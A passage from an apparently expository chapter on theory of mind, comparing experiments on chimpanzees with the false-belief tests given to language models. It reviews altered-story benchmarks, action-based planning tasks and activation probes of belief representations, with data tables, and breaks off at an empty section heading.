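| The dominant's door stayed shut | It doesn't know where the food is | It was not facing the food |
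| The food moved after the door shut | It doesn't know where the food is now | It was not facing the food when the food reached its present place |
| A new dominant arrived | The newcomer knows nothing | The newcomer was not there |

More controls of the same sort would not help, because both explanations can account for the result of any new control.

Povinelli and Vonk thought that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what will happen next, rather than only reacting to stimuli. People may do the same and also explain the behaviour by mental states. If human ancestors added this ability to explain behaviour to an older predictive system that chimpanzees share, the two species would behave alike in many situations, and people would naturally attribute mental states to both. Our strong impression that a chimpanzee knows what its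 rival is thinking would then be poor evidence that it does.

In 2007, Derek Penn and Povinelli extended the argument to other animals, including birds that hide food. They wanted evidence that an animal represents a mental state as belonging to another individual, and that this representation affects its behaviour in a way the cues alone would not.

Defenders of animal mind-reading argued that it was the simpler explanation. Andrew Whiten had suggested in the 1990s that an animal might connect many cues with many actions through one intermediate state. Suppose four cues indicate that a rival has seen some food, and each should affect four decisions. An animal that connects them all directly needs 4 × 4 = 16 links. If the cues all lead to one idea, "it has seen the food", and the decisions all depend on that idea, the animal needs only 4 + 4 = 8. But eight links are also enough if the intermediate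 idea is "it was facing the food", which is a category of behaviour. Counting links therefore favours some intermediate idea but doesn't show whether that idea is about a mind.

Povinelli and Vonk had their own argument from simplicity. A mind-reading chimpanzee needs categories of behaviour as well as ideas about mental states, so a chimpanzee with only the categories needs less. This argument is not decisive either. To infer that a rival has seen the food, an animal must recognise that the rival is facing it, but it need not have learned a separate rule that rivals facing food tend to take it. It might connect the two only by inferring that the rival has seen the food. The logical problem leaves both possibilities open, so it gives no reason to think that the behaviour-rule account is true.

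Cecilia Heyes raised broader doubts in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998), which surveyed two decades of work and concluded that it had made no substantial progress. Chance, learned associations or reasoning about things other than minds could explain each result that researchers had taken as a sign of theory of mind. In 2015, she urged researchers to test "submentalizing", her term for general processes such as attention and memory that can make an animal look like a mind-reader. Unlike an unspecified behaviour rule, an explanation based on attention or memory makes predictions that an experiment can refute.

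### Tests by private experience

Heyes also proposed a remedy, which Povinelli and Vonk adapted. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue one, and learns that it can see through the blue bucket when it's over its head, but not through the red one. Later it meets two people wearing the buckets and can beg from either. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it seems to be using its own experience of seeing to work out what somebody else can see. The colours must be arbitrary, and the chimpanzee must never have seen anybody wearing a bucket before the test, because otherwise it could have learned a rule about how people in red buckets behave.

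Researchers call this the goggles test because Heyes's original version used mirrored goggles. Infants aged 18 months passed a version with blindfolds, but chimpanzees failed when Vonk and Povinelli tested them using buckets with visors in 2011.

In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) tried two versions at a chimpanzee sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned that a mask was opaque or that they could see through it at close range. The experimenter then held the mask to her face and turned towards one of two toys. Chimpanzees often look where a person is looking, so those that had found the mask opaque should have followed her less if they understood that she could not see through it. They looked at the correct side on about 60 per cent of trials whichever mask they had experienced. Karg and colleagues suggested that chimpanzees may follow a turning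 head too automatically for the test to reveal what they understand.

The second version was a competition. An experimenter sat opposite the chimpanzee with a box on either side of her, and pulled the food away if she saw the animal reaching for it. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid of black fly screen. While the lids were open, the chimpanzee could see through the screen. Once they were closed, both looked opaque to the chimpanzee, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. The chimpanzee could work out which box would hide its hand only by remembering that it had seen through the screen earlier.

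The 18 chimpanzees in this test chose the opaque box on about 56 per cent of trials, significantly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. They did about equally well when the second lid was obviously transparent, and had no significant preference when the experimenter was out of the room. The effect is small, amounting to between 13 and 14 correct choices in 24 trials, compared with 12 by guessing. Only ten of the 18 scored above 50 per cent with the screen, and no single chimpanzee did significantly better than chance. The experiment is therefore evidence about the group, and a researcher could not use it to identify which chimpanzees understand seeing.

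The animals got food only from the opaque box while the experimenter was watching, so they might have learned to choose it during the test, but they did not improve between sessions. Karg and colleagues found another explanation harder to exclude. The chimpanzee may have learned that one can see through the screen, imagined a line from the experimenter's eyes to the food, and avoided food when nothing blocked that line. It would then be thinking about lines and barriers without any idea of what seeing is like. Karg and colleagues replied that the chimpanzee would still need to imagine how the closed screen looks from the other side, which is close to taking another's perspective.

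### Apes that look ahead

After years of failures, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, gave apes a task designed for infants. They showed films to 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and recorded the apes' eye movements. In the films, a person sees someone in an ape costume, called Kong, hide an object in one of two places. The person leaves, and Kong takes the object away. When the person returns and reaches between the two places, an ape that understands false belief should look where the person thinks the object is.

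The apes did so. In the harder version, Kong also moved the object to the other place before removing it, so the place where the ape last saw the object was the wrong answer. The researchers scored each ape from −1 to +1 according to how much longer it looked at the correct place than at the other. The average for 12 apes was 0.65, which means that about 82 per cent of the time they spent looking at either place was spent on the correct one.

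Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, compared apes with infants. The infant results have since proved hard to repeat, so we can no longer learn much from the comparison about what the apes understood.

Heyes suggested that ordinary memory could explain where the apes looked. For example, the person's return might remind an ape of where the object had been when the person was last there. To test this kind of explanation, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, made a film with a similar sequence of movements but with inanimate objects instead of characters. If the apes had been responding to such general cues, they should have looked at the same place as before, but they did not. This counts against Heyes's explanation, but it does not rule out a behaviour rule such as "people search where they last saw a thing",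 because that rule would apply only to people.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), therefore combined the film with a goggles test. They randomly assigned 47 apes to two groups. One group learned that a cloth barrier was opaque, while the other learned that an identical-looking barrier was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched the same film, in which the person hides behind the barrier while Kong moves the object and then takes it away. The first group should therefore expect the person to have a false belief, while the second should expect the person to have seen everything and have no reason to search in either place.

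| Measure | Opaque barrier | See-through barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Which box the ape looked at first | No significant difference between the groups | |
| Which box the ape looked at for longer | The box where the person last saw the object | Neither box |
| Apes in the comparison of looking times | 13 | 17 |

The difference in looking time between the groups was significant (p = 0.033), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 per cent of the time. But Kano and colleagues had planned to use two measures, and only looking time showed a significant difference. A strict correction for testing both would require a p-value below 0.025. The looking times also came from only 30 of the 47 apes. The result is encouraging, but the experiment needs repeating.

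The opaque group also provides a small replication of the 2016 study. The 11 apes in that group that had not seen the harder film before scored 0.52 on average, which means they spent about 76 per cent of their looking time on the correct box.

Kano and colleagues also answered objections that Heyes had raised to a similar experiment with infants. She had suggested that infants who had worn the see-through blindfold might have found it less distracting and so paid more attention to the object's removal. Among the apes, attention to these events did not differ between the groups. She had also wondered whether the infants recognised the cloth from home, so the researchers chose materials that the apes did not usually see. The same experimenter handled both barriers with the same movements.

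Researchers have also tested how apes act, rather than only where they look. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) reports that apes helped a person differently depending on whether the person had a true or a false belief about where an object was. A behaviour rule could also produce this result, because the person with the true belief had watched the object move.

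### How much a test has to prove

The philosopher Robert Lurz pointed out that the goggles test does not fully escape the logical problem. An ape might use its private experience to learn that a barrier is opaque, and then apply a rule it already has about what others do when something opaque blocks their view. The test excludes rules that the ape could have learned by watching people with that barrier, but not a general rule about clear lines between eyes and objects.

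Lurz proposed tests in which things look different from how they are. For example, a lens could make a small grape look large. A chimpanzee that considers only whether a rival has a clear line of sight should expect the rival to respond to the grape's real size. One that considers how things look to others should expect the rival to prefer the small grape. The two accounts therefore make different predictions, though a sceptic could remove the difference by adding a rule about lenses to the first account.

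Marta Halina, another philosopher, argued in 2015 that it is unreasonable to demand a test whose results no behaviour rule could explain. Every science that explains observations by something unobservable faces the same difficulty. A physicist who explains meter readings by an electric current could, in principle, replace the current with a long list of rules connecting the readings. Philosophers call this the theoretician's dilemma, and physicists believe in currents without waiting for it to be solved. By the same argument, we would also have to deny that other people have theory of mind, because we infer their thoughts from what they say and do.

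This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof, but researchers still need controls to choose between mind-reading and a specific rival, such as Heyes's explanation from memory. People may also predict one another's behaviour without thinking about beliefs. Kristin Andrews argued in 2005 that we often rely on habits, past behaviour or what is usual in a situation, so successful prediction was a poor test for theory of mind. She recommended studying whether chimpanzees look for explanations when somebody behaves unexpectedly.

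In *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, Tomasello and Call (2006) objected that sceptics invent a new rule for each result and rarely show that the animals had any chance to learn it. For example, a chimpanzee that grew up in a forest has little experience of people behind fly screens. Language models are trained on many false-belief stories, so a learned rule may plausibly explain a chatbot's answers even when it would be a far-fetched explanation of a chimpanzee's behaviour.

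The case for mind-reading is stronger when experiments use different cues. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022) describes an experiment in which a man who has been feeding a chimpanzee stands up and turns towards a second bucket of food. Chimpanzees normally rush to that bucket ahead of him, but they stay where they are for longer if a walkie-talkie beyond him has just called, as if they understood that he was going to answer it. The man moves the same way in both cases, so a rule about his movement alone cannot explain the difference, and a sceptic would need another rule, about people and noises.

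How much several successes count for depends on how likely the animals were to have the rules. Suppose that a chimpanzee that understands seeing would pass 80 per cent of a set of experiments, and that one without this understanding would happen to have a suitable rule for 50 per cent. Five passes then favour understanding by a factor of

(0.8 / 0.5)⁵ ≈ 10.5

But each failure multiplies this figure by 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, so two failures reduce it to about 1.7. The calculation should therefore include the failures with begging, with masks and with two pieces of fruit. The experiments must also be independent. If a single broad rule about clear lines of sight would produce all five passes, the sceptic has to assume only that rule, and the five experiments provide little more evidence than one.

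The animal evidence also makes a simple yes or no answer about theory of mind unlikely. Krupenye and Call (2020) think that theory of mind probably consists of several interacting mechanisms, whose relationships remain unclear. If so, an animal could understand what a rival has seen without understanding that the rival is mistaken.

### Why living species do not form a ladder

Psychologists once arranged animals in a ladder, comparing learning in fish, rats, cats, monkeys and people as if each species were a step on the way to the next. In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell traced this habit to the *scala naturae*, or scale of nature, an ancient ranking of living things from lowest to highest. They objected that evolution had produced a branching tree. Monkeys did not descend from cats, or cats from rats. All are living species on separate branches, and each has kept evolving since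 its branch split from the others.

A series of living animals therefore cannot show the order in which an ability evolved, even if each does better than the one before. Hodos and Campbell recommended comparing related branches to infer what their common ancestor was like. If humans and all the great apes can anticipate actions based on false beliefs, for instance, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor could too. But close relationship alone does not show that two species share an ability, because a new ability can evolve on one branch only. Povinelli and Vonk pointed out that some bats find their way by echoes while their closest living relatives do not.

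An ability can also appear on distant branches of the evolutionary tree. In a 2016 study, ravens first learned to look through a peephole. When the peephole was open and they heard another raven behind the wall, they hid their food as if that bird were watching, although they could not see another bird. The common ancestor of ravens and apes lived more than 300 million years ago, so if ravens and chimpanzees both understand seeing, the ability probably arose separately in each. A scale that ranks every bird below every monkey would give no reason to look for it in ravens.

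Machines do not descend from one another in the order of Hintze's four types either. Chatbots come from research on neural networks and translation, not from Deep Blue, and building them did not require self-driving cars to exist first. Engineers can also join branches that began separately, which is much rarer among animals. AlphaGo's history is neither a ladder nor quite a tree, because the program combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

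## Story and action tests of theory of mind in language models

Psychologists can ask a language model, but not a chimpanzee, where Sally will look for her marble. The model's answer is easy to score but hard to interpret, because the Sally-Anne story probably appeared many times in its training data. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out whether such answers depend on what the characters know, first by altering the stories and more recently by also having models act.

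### False-belief stories and their altered versions

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone trying to build it in. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside. Kosinski gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 unfinished sentences about the story and recorded the probability it assigned to each ending. The model assigned 100 per cent to "popcorn" for what Sam would see on opening the bag, and 99 per cent to "chocolate" for what she believed was in it. It also passed a version of the Sally-Anne story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school.

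Kosinski published a larger study in 2024. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks to rule out memorised stories. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski thought that either models that pass have theory of mind or psychologists should doubt the tests they have used on children for decades, and he preferred to trust the tests.

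Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied within weeks. He made small changes to the two stories that should have changed the answer, and GPT-3.5 mostly gave the old one:

| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing in particular | Chocolate (98%) |
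| A friend Sam trusts has told her what is in the bag | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | The cat is in the box | In the first container (94%) |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | The cat is on the box | On the basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The cat is in the box | In the basket (97%) |
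| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the box | In the basket (99%) |

The transparent bag became the best-known case. Sam can see the popcorn, so the label should not mislead her, and a model that takes account of what she can see should answer popcorn. GPT-3.5 did a little better when the unfinished sentence was about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, favouring popcorn over chocolate by 58 to 36 per cent. But an accidental extra space in the text reversed this, to 53 per cent for chocolate and 39 for popcorn, and Ullman had to correct an earlier version of his paper.

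Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplication problems but fails at 213 × 261, we suspect that it has memorised the easy ones, even though its score is about 99 per cent. This is a good argument as long as the hard problem requires only multiplication.

Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested the alterations systematically. Kosinski had found that GPT-4 solved about 90 per cent of the stories with misleading labels, according to *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024). When Shapira and colleagues made the containers transparent, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right only 18.8 per cent of the time. Guessing between two foods would give 50 per cent, but the models usually chose the food on the label.

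### When people fail too

Ullman and Shapira's group assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The models still did worse than people. But if many adults also get an altered story wrong, a model's wrong answer does not by itself show that it lacks theory of mind.

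The alterations were a side experiment in a larger comparison of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people. Strachan and colleagues used five kinds of test, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, stories about misleading remarks, and faux pas. They gave each test to each model in 15 separate chats. The people and all three models did almost perfectly on the ordinary false-belief stories, and GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and misleading remarks.

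Most of these tests were already public, and Keller and Eisenmann repeat the criticism that GPT-4 may have memorised them. But Strachan and colleagues had also written new stories with the same logic and different details, and GPT-4 did no worse on those. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had simply memorised the wording. It could still have learned the plot, in which someone leaves, an object is moved and the right answer is the object's original location, and only a test with an altered plot can check for that.

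The faux pas test produced the most instructive result. In one story, Lisa visits her friend Jill's new house and calls the curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The important question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer to every question of this type is no. GPT-4 scored lower than people, while LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people and was nearly perfect.

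Both scores were misleading. Of 349 answers from the two GPT models, only two said that the speaker had known. Nearly all the other errors were answers that the story did not give enough information to tell. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 was right every time. Its earlier errors came from a tendency not to commit to an answer, perhaps because OpenAI trains its models not to assert what they cannot support.

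LLaMA2-70B passed the original test, but the answer was always "no", so a model could get full marks by assuming that nobody ever knows anything. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions, in which the speaker seemed not to know, might or might not have known, or seemed to know. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ significantly between speakers who seemed to know and those who might or might not have known. GPT-4 was therefore better than LLaMA2-70B at working out what speakers knew, even though it had failed the original test.

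### One story, several explanations

Paul Bloom and Tim German argued in 2000 that psychologists should stop treating the false-belief task as *the* test of theory of mind. A child may fail it only because the story is hard to follow. A child may also understand a good deal about minds, such as what people want, before understanding false beliefs. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the first point to AI and argue that researchers often overlook task demands that can keep a model from showing an ability it has.

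Passing a test can be just as misleading as failing one. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. Swapping the two rooms would show whether the model was relying on this shortcut.

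Pi and colleagues looked for the cause of failure in the transparent-container stories. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say which of the two she loves eating. Pi and colleagues added a few words at a time, each spelling out something that the model might have failed to infer. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to every version of each:

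| What the added words say | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| Anna looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| Anna looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| Anna looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Stating that anyone can see inside made no difference, so the word "transparent" was probably not what caused GPT-4's trouble. The sentence about the label is almost the same as the most helpful one, so extra length did not cause the improvement. Mentioning something in Anna's mind was not enough either, since the sentence about visualising helped less than the one about recognising. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 54 per cent with the most helpful sentence.

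Keller and Eisenmann conclude that many of these errors come from a poor grasp of the physical world, because a language model has never seen a transparent bag. The results do not support this well, since the physical explanation did not help GPT-4, while a statement about what Anna recognised did. GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at a thing comes to know what it is. This is close to the link between seeing and knowing that Hare and colleagues tested in chimpanzees, so it is hard to call the failure unrelated to theory of mind. The last sentence in the table nearly states the answer, but GPT-4's success with it shows that the model could use a fact about Anna's knowledge once it had one, which is more than matching the story to a familiar pattern.

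A further control could separate these explanations on this one story. It borrows the idea of Zaitchik's photograph, which tested children on outdated information that was not in anybody's mind. Suppose that a camera takes a picture through the side of the transparent container, and the model has to say which food the picture shows. The wording should be as close to Anna's story as possible, and the question about Anna should be what she believes is inside, so that her tastes don't matter. The pattern of answers would then be informative:

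| Opaque container: Anna believes | Transparent container: Anna believes | Transparent container: the picture shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam | Jam | Jam | The model follows the label |
| Jam | Jam | Ice cream | The model has trouble with what Anna learns by looking |
| Jam | Ice cream | Ice cream | The model takes account of what Anna can see |
| Ice cream | Ice cream | Ice cream | The model reports the real contents |

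A researcher should also swap the two foods, as Pi and colleagues did, in case a model associates one of them with containers. Even a model that showed the third pattern might be following a rule about clear lines of sight. Experiments on apes face the same logical problem.

Some altered stories have their own faults. In one of Shapira's, a hard drive holds audio files but is, "confusingly", labelled as video, and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues point out that "confusingly" leads readers to expect someone to be confused. Readers also assume that a writer mentions a label for a reason, whereas a child watching dolls can ignore an irrelevant one. Companies train chatbots to pay attention to what users seem to mean, which could make the chatbots worse at such stories.

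Altered stories also become less useful as tests once they are published, because a company can train its next model on them, deliberately or not. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a failure, because the model stops making the mistake without necessarily reasoning any better. Ullman's transparent bag story has been public since February 2023, so a new model's success with it is now weak evidence of theory of mind. To test whether the weakness is gone, researchers have to invent an alteration that nobody has published.

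### What 41 small models could do

Outsiders cannot check what data a closed model such as GPT-4 was trained on, or whether the company has changed the model since the last test. Trott, Taylor and colleagues therefore tested 41 models whose weights anyone can download (*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, 2026). They wanted to know how much theory of mind a learner could acquire from language alone.

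They used 12 stories from an earlier study. In one, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. Each story has 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differ in four ways:

- whether David is there when the wine moves
- whether the last sentence says where David "thinks" the wine is or where he looks for it
- which place the story mentions first
- which place it mentions last

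The passage breaks off just before the final word. For each model, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

L = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

L should be positive if David was away, because he will think the wine is still in the garage, and negative if he saw it move. A model is *sensitive* to what David knows if L is reliably higher when he was away. It is *accurate* if L also has the right sign. If L is 3 when David was away and 1 when he was present, the model is sensitive but right only half the time, because L is positive in both cases.

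Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive. The average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, while always naming the same kind of place would give 50 per cent. The best models reached 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for 613 people who each read one passage. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for every tenfold increase in parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). But the best models were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as the largest of the 41.

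These are small models, and their scores do not represent the best AI of 2026. Trott and colleagues deliberately left out the leading closed models. They also measured the probability each model gave to the next word, so no model could write out its reasoning first, as leading models now do. In an additional test, seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8 to 73.4 per cent, no better than the best small models. Phrasing the task as a question instead of an unfinished sentence raised the average accuracy of the models trained to follow instructions only from 59.4 to 62 per cent.

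The study also found that both people and models were more likely to name the old place when the sentence said "David thinks" than when it said that he looks. This may be because people often say someone "thinks" something when they doubt it themselves, which a model could learn from word use alone. The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. But whether the character had seen the object move affected people much more than any of the 41 models. Word associations may therefore explain the small effect of "thinks", but the associations these models learned do not fully explain how people keep track of what a character knows.

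### From answering to acting

In most of these tests, the question directs the model's attention to somebody's belief. In ordinary life, an assistant has to notice without being asked that, for example, a colleague has not seen the new schedule, and then do something about it.

Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this difference in 2024 with SimpleToM, a set of very short stories. One story, also used by Hendrycks and colleagues, is about Mary and the mouldy crisps. The model must say whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or complain, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Models that answered the first question correctly often got the second wrong, and did even worse on the third. They could state that Mary didn't know about the mould but didn't use this to predict or judge what she did.

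In a 2025 paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues argue that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. The models they tested could be good at predicting but poor at adapting, even with partners whose behaviour was very simple. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a model might predict that its opponent will play rock again and still not play paper.

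Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, ran 200 simulated scenes in which the right action depends on who knows what. In one, a man asks his companion, "Can you open the window?" If only the companion knows that the handle is broken, the man is making a request, and the companion should explain the problem. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the man is asking whether the window still opens. GPT-4o-mini often chose actions that did not fit the characters' beliefs. It is a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

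Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested stronger models with a reversed version of the Sally-Anne story. They told the model which beliefs the characters should end up with, instead of asking what Sally believes. The model could move objects, change them, and send people in and out of rooms, but it could not persuade anyone by talking. For example, to make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is really in the box, the model has to let her see it in the basket, send her out, and then move it to the box. Harder tasks combined up to three goals or required one character to have a belief about another's belief. The 600 tasks were set in places such as a hotel and a hospital.

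Every task had a matching set of questions about a story in which the goal had already come about. The published counts for the 440 tasks with false beliefs allow a direct comparison of answering and acting:

| Model | Answered all the questions | Reached the goal by acting | Reached it where the answers were right | Reached it where an answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
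| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |

The first three models answered at least four-fifths of the question sets correctly but reached fewer than half of the goals. GPT-5 had no such gap. It also reached 73 per cent of the goals for which it had got a matching question wrong, so its answers were a poor guide to what it could do. Slater and colleagues suggest that companies now train models so heavily to act that a task may suit them better than a quiz. Another possible reason is that a model can choose a simple plan when it acts, but has to follow whatever story it gets when it answers questions.

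GPT-5 was also the only model to do better than the 40 people in the study, who moved characters and objects on a screen with a mouse. The people had first passed two easy tasks of the same kind, so they understood the game. Slater and colleagues found that people's results varied less across settings, and suggest that the models may depend more on the wording. The evidence for this is weak for GPT-5. The variance of its pass rates on false-belief tasks across the five settings was 0.0017, and with 88 such tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a variance of up to about 0.8 × 0.2 / 88, or 0.0018.

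Success at planning does not show what kind of reasoning the model used. A model could reach many of the goals by applying the rule that people think a thing is where they last saw it. But a plan has to meet several conditions at once and in the right order, so it is harder to succeed by recalling a familiar ending.

Games test whether a player can adapt to an opponent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used one in which a worker repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models and 67 people played the worker for 150 rounds against a program that adjusted to what they seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Three older models earned less, but improved when the researchers had them predict the employer's choice before each move:

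| Model | Average payoff per round | With a prediction first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer successfully, yet all three models earned much more, so understanding the opponent cannot fully explain the improvement. Groups of players that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so the extra step may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive. As with false-belief stories, how a player got its score in such a game has to be checked separately. Sohail and colleagues also had models and people play rock-paper-scissors against opponents of different sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent and did better than people.

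The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, so none of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which are more capable in most other ways.

### Human answers or human computations

Hu and colleagues think researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind largely because "having" it can mean two things. A person sees what somebody else does (A) and forms a belief about their mental state (M) by some mental process f, so that f(A) = M. Having theory of mind can mean that a model arrives at the same M as a person, or that it gets there by the same f. Most researchers who report success have compared models' answers with people's, while most who report failure have altered the stories to test whether the process is the same, so both groups can be right about the same model.

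The difference matters because a model may have an easy way to get the answers right without theory of mind. Psychologists test whether animals and children recognise themselves by putting a red mark on their forehead and showing them a mirror. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes without recognising itself, though the test may still be a good one for children.

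This also answers Kosinski's dilemma. A test can be valid for one kind of test-taker and not for another, just as a spelling test is valid for a child but not for a dictionary. Ullman noted that children hear far less language than a model is trained on, so they have less chance to learn a shortcut, and that we have reason to think children and models are built differently.

Hu and colleagues want tests to focus on the computations behind a model's answers. They recommend sets of tasks that vary what a character sees, wants and believes while keeping the underlying principle the same. In one such set, a model learns from scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. It then has to apply the same principle to a figure that can go through a hole in a barrier. They also recommend using open models that do not change between tests, and measuring human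 performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

Their standard is hard to apply, because psychologists do not agree on what people compute. Some think we work backwards from actions to the beliefs and desires that would make sense of them, while others think we imagine ourselves in the other person's place or respond directly to visible cues. Millière and Rathkopf add that it is a prejudice to dismiss a model's method merely because it differs from the human one. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers on theory of mind and AI, question whether engineers should aim for human-like social intelligence at all. Human reasoning about other minds developed under pressures that AI systems do not face, such as the risk of exclusion from a group.

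Matching human answers is no better as a definition. People got 17 per cent of Trott's passages wrong, so a model that made no mistakes would match them less well than one that made the same mistakes. A model can represent other minds and use those representations without making human errors or using human methods. It does need an internal state that represents Anna's belief, changes when Anna looks through the side of the container, and affects what the model says or does next. Results from altered stories and planning tasks can make it more or less likely that a model has such a state, but researchers can also look for it directly in the model's activations.

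## Looking inside models for representations of belief

A system that represents what Sally believes should have one internal variable for where she thinks the marble is. Several cues should affect this variable, since Sally may see Anne move the marble, hear about it from a friend or find the basket empty. The system should use the variable to predict where Sally will look, what she will say and whether an empty basket will surprise her, so changing the variable directly should change all these predictions. A set of separate behaviour rules need not contain such a variable, and changing one rule would affect only its own prediction.

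Psychologists could not make such a change in a chimpanzee, but researchers can make it in any language model whose weights are public. They must also show that the variable they find represents Sally's belief, and not just where she last saw the marble. They can test this with stories in which a friend tells Sally where the marble is. If hearing and seeing change the same variable, it can't be just a record of what she saw.

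### Reading a belief from the activations

The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used this method on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of the paper's stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" followed the story.

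The probe took the output x of one attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier in the text, and computed

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusted w and b until p was close to 1 when Noor would accept the statement and close to 0 when she would not. A second probe was trained in the same way to predict whether the statement was true. Many heads contained information about whether the statement was true. Most contained nothing usable about Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images, with similar results for a character in a simple grid world. However, the representation of a character's belief is less stable than that of the truth. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language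 Models* (2026), it shifts when researchers reword the prompt in ways that should not matter.

A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Zhu and colleagues therefore pushed the activations of the best heads in the direction that the probes associated with "Noor believes this, but it is false". They did the same with a second model, DeepSeek-7B:

| Model | Right when Noor saw the swap | Right when she did not | Right in both versions of a story |
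|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B after the push | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B after the push | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random pushes of the same kind made little difference. The non-random push made Mistral much better at telling the two versions apart, but it did not do the same for DeepSeek. DeepSeek gained 27 percentage points on one version and lost 10 on the other, while the share of stories in which it got both versions right hardly changed. The push may mainly have made it favour the outdated answer.

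Zhu and colleagues also tested whether Mistral uses the same information for other predictions. They applied the direction they had found with belief questions while the model predicted what the character would do. Accuracy on the false-belief versions rose from 30 to 40 per cent. When the model inferred a belief from an action, false-belief accuracy rose from 22 to 38 per cent, but true-belief accuracy fell from 91 to 73 per cent. This is some evidence that the tasks share a variable, though a clear case would show larger effects.

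### Copying activations between stories

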